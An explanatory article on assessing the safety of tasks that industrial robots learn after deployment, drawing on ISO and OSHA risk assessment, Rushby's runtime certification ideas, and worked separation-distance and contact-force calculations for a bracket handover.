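# Assuring the safety of newly learned robot tasks at runtime

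## How robots are checked for safety and how they learn new tasks

Runtime assurance of newly learned robot tasks means checking a robot's new task for safety after the robot has gone into service, usually just before it does the task for the first time. Factories normally assess safety before production starts, once engineers have decided what a robot will carry, where it will stand and who will work beside it. But if a robot can learn at its place of work, a worker can teach it a task that the engineers never saw. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, therefore proposed shifting part of the assessment to runtime.

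Runtime is the whole period after deployment, including the time between learning a task and first performing it. Assurance is the work of building justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. A task consists of the robot's job, the objects and tools it uses, the workplace and the people nearby, so moving glass is a different task from moving cardboard even if the arm motion is the same.

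Suppose a worker teaches a robot arm to pick up a steel bracket and hand it to her. The bracket weighs 1.2 kg and has a sharp edge. The arm moves at 0.8 metres per second, reacts to a stop signal in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. (These figures are illustrative.) The engineers who installed the arm assessed it only for moving closed plastic boxes. The motors, brakes and top speed are the same in both jobs, but the bracket job adds a sharp metal edge and puts the worker's hand where the load is.

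### From hazard to harm

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for machine design, defines the basic terms. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm.

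The bracket's edge is a hazard even when the bracket is in its bin and nobody is near. When the worker reaches for it, she is in a hazardous situation. If the arm keeps moving for a moment after her fingers have closed on the steel, that is the hazardous event, and the cut in her palm is the harm. Engineers distinguish these stages because they can intervene at any of them. Someone can file the edge smooth, have the arm set the bracket down on a tray so that nobody touches it while it is moving, or program the arm to stop before the gripper opens. With gloves, the same sequence can still happen, but the cut is shallower.

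ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures are taken. The working assumption is that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later hurt someone if nobody takes measures against it. The standard does not cover damage to property. If the arm drops the bracket and only dents it, the task has failed, but the drop becomes a safety matter if the bracket lands on someone's foot. A learned behaviour can go wrong in either way, so a count of successful handovers is an incomplete measure of safety.

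### The conventional risk assessment

ISO requires a machine's designer to take five actions in order: determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse; identify the hazards and hazardous situations; estimate the risk of each; evaluate that risk and decide whether to reduce it; and remove the hazard or reduce the risk. The first four actions make up the risk assessment. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision, still covers identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating risk, and reducing it.

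OSHA, the United States agency for workplace safety, describes a seven-step risk assessment for industrial robots, based on a method from the American robot industry. Assessors first define the robot's intended use: its normal and unusual sequences of operation, its expected contact with people, and the space it may enter. They then list everything workers will do in and around that space, even changing an overhead lamp. ISO and OSHA call these human activities "tasks", which can mislead readers from robot learning, where a task is the robot's job. A handover is a new task in both senses, since the arm has a new job and so does the person who takes the bracket.

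The assessors list the hazards of each activity, such as crushing, cutting, heat or awkward posture. They estimate the risk of each combination of activity and hazard from how severe the injury could be, how often and how long the worker is in the hazard zone, and how well she could notice the danger and get away. Exposure might be rare and escape easy with the boxes, but with the bracket she is exposed in every cycle and can't rely on getting away, because the job requires her to hold out her hand. The risk level also determines the required "performance level" of each safety function, a grade for how dependably that part of the control system must work.

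The assessors then choose protective measures in an order of preference. If the initial risk is medium or higher, OSHA wants the main measure to be a safer design or a safeguard, and does not accept warnings or instructions as the main measure. The assessors compare the performance level their measures achieve with the level the risk requires, and repeat the process until the measures reach at least that level.

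Fences are the standard way to keep people safe from robots, but a robot that hands things to people has to share their space. OSHA lists the techniques for shared spaces. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors detect an approaching person and the control system slows or stops the robot before contact. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force too low to cause injury. With hand-guided control, the robot moves only while a worker steers it and holds down a control. A monitored standstill, in which the robot stays powered but any movement triggers an immediate stop, supplements the other techniques.

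During validation, the assessors check whether the safety measures work in the actual installation. For a force-limited arm, someone has to measure the force and pressure of each foreseeable contact and compare them with the limits for the body part involved. The test has to distinguish contact with a hand that can move away from contact with a hand that the arm traps against a fixture. OSHA warns against relying on the installer's word or a quick visual inspection, and says nobody should start a hazardous task until the team has validated the assessment and trained the workers on it. A force measurement made while the gripper holds a plastic box is poor evidence about the same push when the gripper holds a part with a steel edge in front.

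A safety assessment applies to one particular use of a robot. ISO (2025), in its revised standard for installing industrial robots, ISO 10218-2, dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be validated as collaborative. The application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the machine. ISO gives the example that a small hot metal bolt can do harm, while a large box of paper tissues cannot. Before that revision, OSHA had already advised assessing identical robots in the same plant separately, because they may handle different parts, or one may stand next to a walkway and the other next to a wall. OSHA also expects a further assessment before people carry out any new or modified operating task. By that reasoning, the earlier assessment for the plastic boxes does not cover the bracket, even though the arm's hardware is unchanged.

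### Assurance cases and certification

An assurance case arranges findings from a risk assessment into an explicit argument, with claims and evidence, that a system is safe in a stated use. For the original job, the top claim might be that the arm is acceptably safe while it moves closed plastic boxes at this workstation. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the arm stops within a stated time and that contact with a bystander stays below the force limits. The brake tests and force measurements would be the evidence for these narrower claims. The argument would also depend on assumptions, such as the load having no sharp edges.

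The bracket makes that assumption false, but the brake tests still count if the bracket weighs no more than the boxes did. With an argument in this form, an engineer can see which parts have to be redone.

Certification is a decision by an authorised body, or by a manufacturer where the rules allow it, to declare that a system meets stated requirements. Eder and colleagues say robots need it when they enter the market, as assurance that deploying them poses no unacceptable risk. A certifier may rely on an assurance case, but many certificates are based on a checklist of requirements, and many assurance cases never lead to a certificate. Engineers can revise one part of an assurance case as soon as the facts change, while a certificate stays as issued until someone amends or withdraws it.

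How much a new task affects a robot's safety argument depends on what the argument relies on. Traditional industrial robots work in cages, and, as Eder and colleagues point out, their owners had to show only that the isolation was effective, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot's own technology is safe. A caged arm can learn a great deal without weakening that argument, provided that nothing it handles can leave the cage. For an arm that hands brackets to a person, the safety argument must also cover the learned behaviour.

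### How robots acquire new tasks

In conventional teaching, a trained programmer moves the arm through a path with a hand-held control unit, and the controller stores a series of positions. Only those positions change, and anybody can replay them. OSHA gives a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second for this mode, so the example arm, at 0.8 metres per second, would later run more than three times as fast as the programmer had seen it move. Studies in Sweden and Japan, which OSHA summarises, indicated that many robot accidents occur outside normal operation, during installation, programming and maintenance. On-site learning repeats something like the programming stage during the working day, and involves people who are not programmers.

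*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the software that performs a task into learned models and what it calls the harness. The models' behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training. The harness is everything around the models: prompts, memory, stored skills, the logic that splits a job into steps and recovers from errors, and the controller code. New behaviour can come from changes to either part, depending on how the robot learns.

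In learning from demonstration, a robot derives a policy (a rule that turns what it senses into actions) from examples that a teacher performs or guides. Eder and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. The robot may learn a direct mapping from observations to actions, in which case learning changes the mapping's parameters. It may learn a model of the world and a reward function, which scores outcomes numerically, and compute its policy from these. Or it may learn what each action requires and causes, and then assemble a plan.

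Whichever method it uses, the robot does not copy the teacher exactly. Eder and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the human's because the two had different hands and gripped the pendulum differently. Eder and colleagues conclude that a learned motion needs its own safety assessment even when the demonstration meets the safety requirements. The worker may turn the bracket's edge away from her colleague without thinking of it as part of the lesson, and a two-fingered gripper may not be able to hold the bracket that way.

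Reinforcement learning replaces or supplements the examples with trial and error. The robot tries actions, receives a reward or penalty for each, and adjusts the parameters of its policy to maximise the total. This makes safety difficult because the robot has to take bad actions as well as good ones to learn. An arm that learns from a penalty for dropping the bracket has to drop it sometimes, and Eder and colleagues regard such violations of safety requirements as intolerable when people work close by during learning. The reward also covers only what its designers included. If it counts only speed and drops, the direction of the sharp edge has no effect on what the robot learns.

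Many newer robots start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produces robot movements. Its makers train it on data from many tasks, and the user then adapts it. The established method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on demonstrations of the new task and changes either all of its weights or a small set of them. Google DeepMind (2025) released one such model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, to selected testers in June 2025. It runs locally on two-armed robots, and the company says it can adapt to a new domain with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. At a minute each, 100 demonstrations would take one person under two hours.

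Fine-tuning a robot on a new task can put the approval of an earlier one in doubt. The weights that produce the bracket handover may also produce the box-moving behaviour that the engineers assessed, and retraining can make a network worse at tasks it has already learned. Zhou and colleagues describe continual learning, the study of how to train models on one task after another, as an effort to limit this forgetting.

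Researchers are also trying to help robots adapt during operation with less human effort. *Agentic-VLA* (Jin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that generates its own reward functions and breaks long tasks into sub-goals, while a second model guides its exploration. The system stores the resulting policy weights and reuses them as a starting point for similar tasks. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, this approach raised the success rate on tasks without demonstrations from 0 to 31.2 per cent. At that rate, a robot arm would still fail at a new task more than two-thirds of the time.

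Other recent methods keep the model's weights fixed and change the input it receives. *One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot policy that gets its information about a new task from a single video of a person, with no robot demonstrations or further optimisation. In *VLRLA* (2026), the policy uses a running record of its own observations, actions and rewards, and its success rate improves during deployment. The experiments were mostly in simulation, with some adaptation to unseen scenarios on real robots.

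A robot can also acquire a task by combining skills that it already has. When a worker says "hand me the bracket", a language model writes a plan or a short program that calls stored skills for locating, grasping, carrying and releasing. Only the plan or program is new, and the weights don't change. An engineer can read the plan before the robot moves, which isn't practical with millions of weights. But skills that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Opening the gripper above a shelf was harmless with a plastic box, but the same command above an open palm could injure the worker. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has funded work on this problem. It considers current assurance methods inadequate for robots that carry out complex spoken or written directions in open surroundings, and lists false confidence and invented content among the errors of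 the underlying models.

Zhou and colleagues found that people still design the training for most systems and make the final choice of which updates to adopt. The practical difficulty is noticing that a robot has changed. OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short codes computed from stored data, to see whether anyone has altered a robot's safety settings since the last inspection. That check would catch a raised speed limit but miss a newly trained policy, unless someone extended it to the model's weights. Even then, it would miss a task the robot picked up from a video, a spoken sentence or a record of past attempts. To detect such tasks, the inspector would need a log of what the robot was shown and told.

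## The case for assessing new tasks at runtime, and the objections

The proposal to check new tasks at runtime grew out of a conflict with a draft standard. In 2014, ISO was preparing TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Under the draft, as Eder and colleagues describe it, experts assess each shared task separately. They identify its hazards and work out values such as the arm's top speed and its minimum distance from a person. Before the robot goes into service, the hardware, software, workplace and task must all be final, and the experts must have foreseen every hazardous condition.

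A robot that learns on site can't meet these terms, because a worker chooses and defines the task only after the engineers have installed the arm. That worker is also the person the assessment should protect.

The argument also depends on the premise that a new task can bring new hazards, as the bracket does. Eder and colleagues add that contacts vary greatly in force, duration and the part of the body hit, both between tasks and between people. They suggest a robot may need a calibration phase with each operator. If so, an assessor lacks some of the necessary facts before deployment, even for a task the engineers planned.

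Eder and colleagues infer that someone must assure every newly learned task, and the learning as well, since the teacher may stand within reach of an arm that can't yet do the task correctly. They conclude that task-specific assurance "may need to be shifted to runtime, at least in part". Their premises support only this cautious conclusion. The premises show that someone has to assess the handover later than usual, but an engineer could do that on a visit the following week, and whether a machine could do any of it would have to be shown separately.

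### Moving the check to runtime

Eder and colleagues took the rest of the argument from John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International. Rushby's *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007) discusses aircraft whose functions share computers. When such a system loads, a configuration file determines how many separate compartments the operating system creates, how much memory and processor time each gets, which programs run in them and which may exchange data. At the time, such a file could run to 50,000 lines, and an error in it could disable many functions at once. Testing was difficult because there were many possible configurations and a system might configure itself only once, at installation.

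If only one configuration were possible, a certifier would compare it directly with the requirements. Rushby proposes automating that comparison and running it at load time, on the configuration the system is about to install.

If a computer can check a behaviour against explicit requirements, the check can wait until runtime. It is also much smaller then, because it only has to cover the behaviour about to be used. Suppose, again for illustration, that a factory has 200 parts, 12 workstations, 5 grippers and 4 ways of presenting a part to a person. That makes 48,000 combinations to assess in advance, and the worker with the bracket is about to use one of them. Rushby similarly argues that analysts working before deployment have to anticipate every state the system might reach, whereas a check during operation only has to consider the states reachable from the current one, and perhaps only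 a short way ahead.

This pattern fits some robot behaviours better than others. A plan that a language model has written for a robot is a fixed text, like a configuration file, and a program can read all of it. A learned policy can produce a different motion for every camera image, so a single behaviour includes a very large number of possible motions. For such a policy, most of the saving comes from repeatedly looking a short way ahead while the arm moves. Just-in-time assurance, which means assessing a behaviour when it is about to be used, partly by automated checks, can therefore take two forms. A pre-execution gate authorises, rejects or defers a task before the robot first performs it, and other checks run while the robot works.

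Rushby also gives an example of a runtime check. A minor program must follow a fixed protocol when it uses a critical resource. A certifier could prove in advance that the program will always comply, or a tool could use the protocol to generate a small component that blocks any step violating it. Eder and colleagues apply this idea to robots. They would constrain the learning algorithm to deliver only results that satisfy the safety requirements, or generate a monitor for each new task that prevents unsafe interactions.

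A year later, Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, described adaptive flight software as the extreme case of "delayed binding", a trend towards settling a system's final form ever later. Rushby argued that if adaptation moves to runtime, some of the assurance should move there too. This is a good reason to want runtime assurance, but it doesn't show that such assurance works, and neither Rushby nor Eder and colleagues tested the idea on a robot. Rushby called his 2007 paper a manifesto, and Eder and colleagues say that theirs poses more questions than it answers.

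### Fixed limits and laboratory tests

If engineers could permanently limit an arm's speed and force so that it could never injure anyone, it would hardly matter what the arm learned. The premise that new tasks bring new hazards would then be false.

It does fail in some workplaces. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose placing little trust in learned components and surrounding them with simpler guards that engineers can verify by conventional means. One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe while it stays inside a set block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when it strays, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI. They say that such "virtual cages" would suit many robots. They also recommend changing the job, where possible, so that a simple guard is enough, for example by giving a driverless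 bus its own track. A robot arm that leaves its parts on a tray behind a barrier could learn many tasks under one fixed limit.

A handover is harder to make safe with fixed limits. If engineers cap contact force at 50 newtons, the flat side of a box might spread that force over 10 square centimetres of skin, a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre. A steel edge 2 centimetres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide would raise the pressure to 2,500. A cap low enough for the sharpest part could make the arm useless for heavy work, and no limit on speed or force protects a person from a hot surface. The engineers could add a list of permitted objects, but checking each new task against that list would itself be a runtime assessment.

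Sending each new skill back to a laboratory would preserve the conventional method. This is probably the right choice for a dangerous task that a factory will repeat for years. But it gives up much of the benefit of teaching robots on site, which is meant to avoid the effort of reprogramming them whenever the work changes. The laboratory would also have to reproduce the workplace and the people in it, because they are part of the task.

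Testing alone also gives limited assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for some number of hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run that long again without failure is about even. If a laboratory ran the handover for 40 hours without an injury, on that evidence alone the chance of another 40 hours without one would be about even. If analysis of the design had already given the laboratory 95 per cent confidence that the system contained no faults, the same test would support a prediction about ten times as long. That confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for most learned components.

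Simulation is a possible compromise. Eder and colleagues discuss a training method in which an operator controls a virtual human while a virtual robot learns to work with it. They suggest assessing what the robot has learned in simulation first, and transferring only what passes to the real robot. Learning in simulation would also protect the teacher. The method's main shortcoming is that it needs a separate model of each person who will work with the robot, and the robot has to repeat the learning for each one.

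### Human judgement and the checker's own reliability

Hazard identification depends heavily on human judgement, so Rushby limits which parts of a certification case can move to runtime. He writes that these parts "must be automated calculations rather than human judgments". *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) adds that certification is ultimately a human judgement and perhaps should not be completely mechanised.

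This is a serious restriction. Suppose the engineers wrote rules for sharp, hot and heavy loads, and the worker teaches the arm to pass her an open tin of solvent. The tin is smooth, cool and light, so it passes every check. The calculations are correct, but they leave out fumes because nobody identified them as a hazard.

Something similar happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although the other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel-control computers, and the one with the better health rating controlled the pumps. As Rushby recounts, a fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps, and the backup systems stayed off because the two computers had not both failed. A monitor checking the computers against their detailed requirements would have detected no violation, because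 the requirements were faulty.

The best reply is to divide the work. People identify types of hazard and write the rules beforehand, the robot applies them, and a person decides when a task involves something they don't cover. A gate built this way has to refer the solvent to a person because nobody has classified it. If the gate approved everything that no rule forbids, it would approve the solvent.

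Rushby's treatment of doubt fits this division. Some writers on safety arguments follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who attached words such as "presumably" to conclusions. Rushby would rather write each doubt down as an explicit assumption, which gives the safety argument this form:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

One can prove that system S satisfies the safety claims C if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. People decide beforehand which assumptions the proof needs, and software can check some of them at runtime. If A₁ is the assumption about sharp edges, which the bracket violates, a gate with reliable information about the part could detect the violation before the arm moves.

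Deferring to a person has weaknesses too. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a robot that uses a language model to turn a person's request into a plan, describes the plan and waits for approval. They consider this safe only if the person and the robot have very similar models of their surroundings. Otherwise, the worker may approve "hand over the bracket" expecting the blunt end first when the robot plans to present the sharp end. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely.

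Another objection is that the checker is itself software and can be wrong. Rushby noted in a talk that a runtime check is part of the assurance case, so it has to be credible too. He wants engineers to show at design time that each component's published model matches its actual behaviour, that the models of interacting components are consistent, and that together they satisfy the safety claims. Runtime checking therefore still requires assurance work, but engineers do much of it once, for the checker, instead of once for every task. This saves work only if the robot learns many tasks that the same models cover.

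Those models have to describe the physical world as well as the software. Rushby gives the example of a jet engine with a thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft. The engine must stay at idle while the reverser's doors are unlatched, or it could blow them off. An analyst who looked only at the data passing between the engine and reverser controllers could not discover this. Likewise, a checker that models the gripper's commands but not the worker's hand can't distinguish a safe release from a dangerous one.

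Information about the new task often comes from sensors, which may be faulty. For simple quantities, Rushby proposes that each sensor report an interval, which is wider when conditions are poor, and that the system combine the intervals. With 2f + 1 sensors, known methods produce a correct interval even if f of them are faulty. Three scales could therefore measure the bracket's weight even if one were broken.

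Recognising objects and people is much harder to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby consider perception the fundamental problem, because a guard that relies on false information about its surroundings gives no protection. They cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and so never established her path. A gate that mistakes a bracket for a box would fail in a similar way, however carefully engineers had verified its rules.

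### When a check comes too late

At 0.8 metres per second, the example arm travels 8 centimetres while it reacts to a stop signal and about 12 more while it brakes. If a check detects the danger when the worker's fingers are 10 centimetres away, stopping will not prevent contact.

An automatic remedy can also be more dangerous than the fault. Rushby describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were struggling to regain control in May 1997. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, which its display system was programmed to treat as implausible. The system reset, blanking the pilots' instruments when they most needed them.

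These examples count mainly against checks during motion. Before the first run the arm is still, so refusing to start is usually safe. This is a strong reason to do as much of the checking as possible at the pre-execution gate.

For checks during motion, Rushby turns to controller synthesis, in which software constructs a controller from models of the system and its surroundings, treating them as players in a game. A state is winning if, whatever the surroundings do next, the controller has a response that leads to another winning state. If the models are right, a controller that stays within the winning states always has a safe response. Finding those states means searching a very large space, and Rushby calls the computation required formidable. A system short of time could instead choose among strategies that engineers prepared in advance, or start from a safe default and look for improvements.

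A pre-execution gate can't prevent accidents during learning, because the finished task doesn't exist yet. Eder and colleagues point to an earlier study in which a robot learned better and failed less often when a human teacher guided its choice of actions, for instance by directing it to a particular object. They think similar guidance could steer a robot away from unsafe actions, but someone would first have to express the safety requirements in a form that the learning algorithm can use.

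### Three positions

People who take these objections seriously can still disagree about how much to assess before deployment. One option is to assess everything beforehand. Another is to have people assess a set of loads, speeds, places and kinds of contact beforehand, called an envelope, and to check at runtime whether each new task stays inside it. The most ambitious option is to generate the checks themselves at runtime. The table shows which premises a supporter of each option has to accept.

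| Premise | Assess everything beforehand | Fix an envelope and check tasks within it | Generate the checks at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full assessment needs the finished task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new task can bring new hazards | Yes | Yes, but the robot may perform it only if people have already assessed hazards of that type | Yes |
| A robot may learn and perform tasks that nobody had specified at deployment | No | Yes | Yes |
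| An automated check can do part of the assessment | Not as a substitute for prior approval | Yes, with rules that people wrote beforehand | Yes, and software can also construct the check |

Supporters of assessing everything beforehand accept the conflict that Eder and colleagues found, and resolve it by barring the arm from any new task until experts have approved it. However strict this looks, its strength depends on how well the experts can understand what they are assessing. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that conventional assurance of a critical system requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, and that machine learning prevents this because the inner workings of trained behaviour are opaque. With months instead of minutes, the experts could find more hazards in the handover, but they would still understand little about the policy's weights.

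The envelope approach resembles what Rushby calls the modest approach, in which software monitors the assumptions of a safety argument at runtime and triggers a recovery when one of them fails. It works to the extent that new tasks combine familiar hazards in new ways. Bloomfield and Rushby's arguments support it more than the other two positions. They favour conventionally engineered guards that check an AI system's behaviour in the circumstances it meets. They also argue that nobody can assure a general-purpose AI without knowing its application, and that developers should add checks once they know the context. But they have in mind engineers building a product, and their paper doesn't establish that the same reasoning applies to a worker who teaches a robot on the factory floor.

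They also suggest making an envelope less crude by preparing several guards, each assured for a narrow set of circumstances, and using a separately assured detector to select the right one. Their example is driving, with one guard for dense traffic and another for the open highway. A robot arm might have one guard for moving boxes and a stricter one for handing over sharp parts. The arm could then move boxes at full speed, but its safety would depend on the detector telling the two jobs apart.

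Generating the checks at runtime requires more trust in automation. Eder and colleagues think it is possible to produce monitors for new tasks from general models of the robot's components and its safety requirements. Rushby's more ambitious approach has software synthesise controllers that guarantee safe behaviour, and he imagines that the synthesis could also produce a certificate for another program to check. But in both proposals, the software works from requirements it has been given. It can turn "keep sharp edges away from hands" into a monitor for this bracket and this worker, but it would not identify solvent fumes as a hazard unless its models already included them.

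A newly generated monitor also has no test history, and nobody has inspected it. Rushby's solution is to trust the models and the synthesis method instead, because if both are sound, the monitor will be too. That could work for an arm following a written plan among known parts. But when the robot relies on a learned policy and a camera that may misidentify the bracket, showing that the models are sound is the hardest part.

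## What has to be true for a new task to be safe

Before a gate can approve the bracket handover, someone has to decide what it must verify. The conventional risk assessment and the problems that learning adds to it lead to six claims:

- The robot and the checker have identified the task correctly.
- The checker knows the hazards that come from the task's objects, tools, workplace and people.
- The arm's motion, and any contact it makes, will stay within limits.
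- The learned policy is competent in the present conditions.
- The robot's earlier tasks and its protective functions still work.
- The assumptions behind the other five claims hold.

### What the robot can observe

Eder and colleagues describe task identification as the key to finding hazards. For a handover, a checker needs to know the goal, the object, the place and the person taking part. The robot can record the lesson, but it can't observe what the teacher meant by it. Suppose the worker demonstrates five handovers and holds out her hand at the same spot each time. The robot may learn to let go when someone takes hold of the bracket, or whenever the bracket reaches that spot. Both rules fit all five examples. The difference appears only when she reaches out late and the robot, following the second rule, drops the bracket on her foot.

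To identify the hazards, the checker needs the bracket's weight, edges and temperature, and similar facts about any tool. An arm with force sensors can weigh the bracket, and its cameras can measure the outline. But an ordinary camera can't measure temperature or identify the liquid in a tin, and it will probably miss an edge a tenth of a millimetre wide. The checker has to get those facts from a parts database or a person. It also needs information about who else may walk past and a map of the surroundings, since a wall or a bin behind the worker could trap her arm.

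The robot's own motion is the easiest thing for it to check. It measures its joint positions and speed continuously, and it can time an emergency stop in a trial with nobody nearby. It locates people less reliably, so any calculation of a safe distance has to allow for sensor error.

Competence is how often the policy succeeds in conditions like the present ones, and it has to be estimated statistically. The robot can count its own successes and failures if it can tell a good handover from a bad one. But twenty successes with dry brackets on an overcast morning are weak evidence of how well the policy will handle oily brackets in afternoon sun.

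After retraining, someone has to retest the earlier tasks. The robot can do this unaided only in simulation or in an empty workplace. ISO's 2025 standard for installing robots requires checksums and a configuration check for the protective functions, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the old and new editions. But a matching checksum doesn't show that the stored settings suit the new task.

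Assumptions are the hardest to observe, partly because people make them without noticing. Someone calculating a distance might assume that nobody approaches the robot faster than a brisk walk. The robot could monitor this assumption with a good enough sensor, but only if somebody had written it down.

### Why a safe demonstration is not enough

The arm's version of the job may be unsafe even if the worker has handed over hundreds of brackets without injury and demonstrates the job to the arm just as carefully. The pendulum swing-up experiment that Eder and colleagues cite shows why.

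In that experiment, Atkeson and Schaal (1997, *Robot learning from demonstration*) used a robot arm shaped roughly like a human arm. The robot learned a reward function from the human demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts, then used both to compute a policy. *Learning tasks from a single demonstration* (Atkeson and Schaal, 1997) describes a preliminary version that used the same approach.

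Simply copying the person's motion was not adequate for the task. Planning with the learned model made learning fast, but Atkeson and Schaal also found it useful to add a component that adjusted the behaviour directly, without a model. This component compensated for errors in the model's structure and for slow model learning.

The teacher's knowledge of safety can be lost at each of these stages. The robot has to infer the reward function, and if it infers only "get the bracket to the hand", it gets no reward for handling the edge as carefully as the worker did. The robot learns its model from attempts that nobody demonstrated. A direct adjustment can change the motion after a checker has approved the plan.

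Atkeson and Schaal studied whether the robot could do the task. Eder and colleagues drew the conclusion about safety themselves, and it is reasonable. They argue that the more a learner's body differs from the teacher's, the more likely the learned motion is to differ too. Safe distances and contact limits depend on speed and posture, so an arm that reaches the same goal by another route needs its own safety calculation. Eder and colleagues ask whether engineers could add safety requirements to the physical models that guide such learning, so that the planner considers only policies that meet them. This would make the learning problem more complex.

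### How far away the person must be

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula in ISO/TS 15066 for the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part. With the arm's speed held constant until it brakes, and the uncertainties gathered into one margin, the formula is:

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d + c

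Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes time t_r to react and t_s to stop, and covers distance d while braking. The margin c allows for how far a hand can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions of person and robot. A system that does not monitor the person's speed has to use 1.6 metres per second for v_h, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

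The example arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and the margin is 0.15 metres. With steady braking, the stopping distance is half the speed multiplied by the stopping time. If the worker moves on to a much heavier bracket, the arm might need 0.5 seconds to stop instead of 0.3.

| Part of the required distance | Original bracket | Heavier bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
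| Arm's travel while it reacts | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 m | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 m |
| Arm's stopping distance | 0.12 m | 0.20 m |
| Margin | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total | 0.99 m | 1.39 m |

The old setting is now 40 centimetres too short. If the arm starts to react when the worker is 0.99 metres away, the arm and the worker can together cover 1.24 metres before the arm stops, so they may collide. The stored setting has not changed, so its checksum still matches, and the arm is following exactly the path it learned.

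A robot could discover this by timing a stop with the new load in its gripper and nobody nearby. It could then keep a larger distance or slow down. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) includes the same relation solved for the robot's speed:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a t_r)² + 2a(S − c)) − a t_r − v_h

For the heavier bracket, the deceleration a is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 metres per second squared. At the old distance of 0.99 metres, the arm may move at up to 0.54 metres per second, so that distance is enough if the arm slows by about a third.

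However, distance can't protect the worker throughout a handover. The permitted speed falls to zero at 0.31 metres, because she could cover 0.16 metres while the arm reacts and the margin accounts for the rest. The arm would have to stand still while she reached across that last 0.31 metres. That is a sensible way to design the job, but the formula doesn't cover whether the gripper opens at the right moment.

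The walking speed may also be too low for someone reaching. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites ISO 13855, a standard for positioning protective sensors, which uses 1.6 metres per second for a walking body but 2.0 for a hand or arm. At 2.0, the original bracket needs 1.15 metres instead of 0.99.

Stopping time has the largest effect on all these results, and it can be hard to determine. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* needed 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 to stop, so the separation distance had to include 0.85 metres just for the person's movement in that time. A humanoid's stopping time is even harder to determine because it depends on the policy that keeps the robot balanced and on where the robot is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* could therefore only use the longest measured time, and it does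 not present the resulting distance as certified. Retraining the balancing policy would mean measuring the stopping time again.

### How fast the bracket may hit someone

If the arm may move while the worker is within reach, the checker also needs a limit on contact. ISO/TS 15066 sets force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. They come partly from a University of Mainz study that applied slow, sustained pressure at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and measured the onset of pain. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification at least doubles the limits.

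Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. They model the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents soft tissue. A robot of effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part of effective mass m_H, which is at rest. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed, u. Momentum stays the same, so:

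m_R v = (m_R + m_H) u

By that moment, part of the energy of motion has gone into the tissue:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) u² = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring of stiffness k stores an energy of F² / 2k when the force on it is F. If F is the largest permitted force, the greatest permitted speed follows:

½ μ v² = F² / 2k, so v = F / √(μk)

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that ISO's derivation assumes a fully inelastic collision. Zanella and colleagues reach the same limit without that assumption, because the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, and whether the two bodies then bounce apart does not affect that peak. They do assume that no outside force acts during the impact, which would be false if a learned policy kept driving the arm forward after contact.

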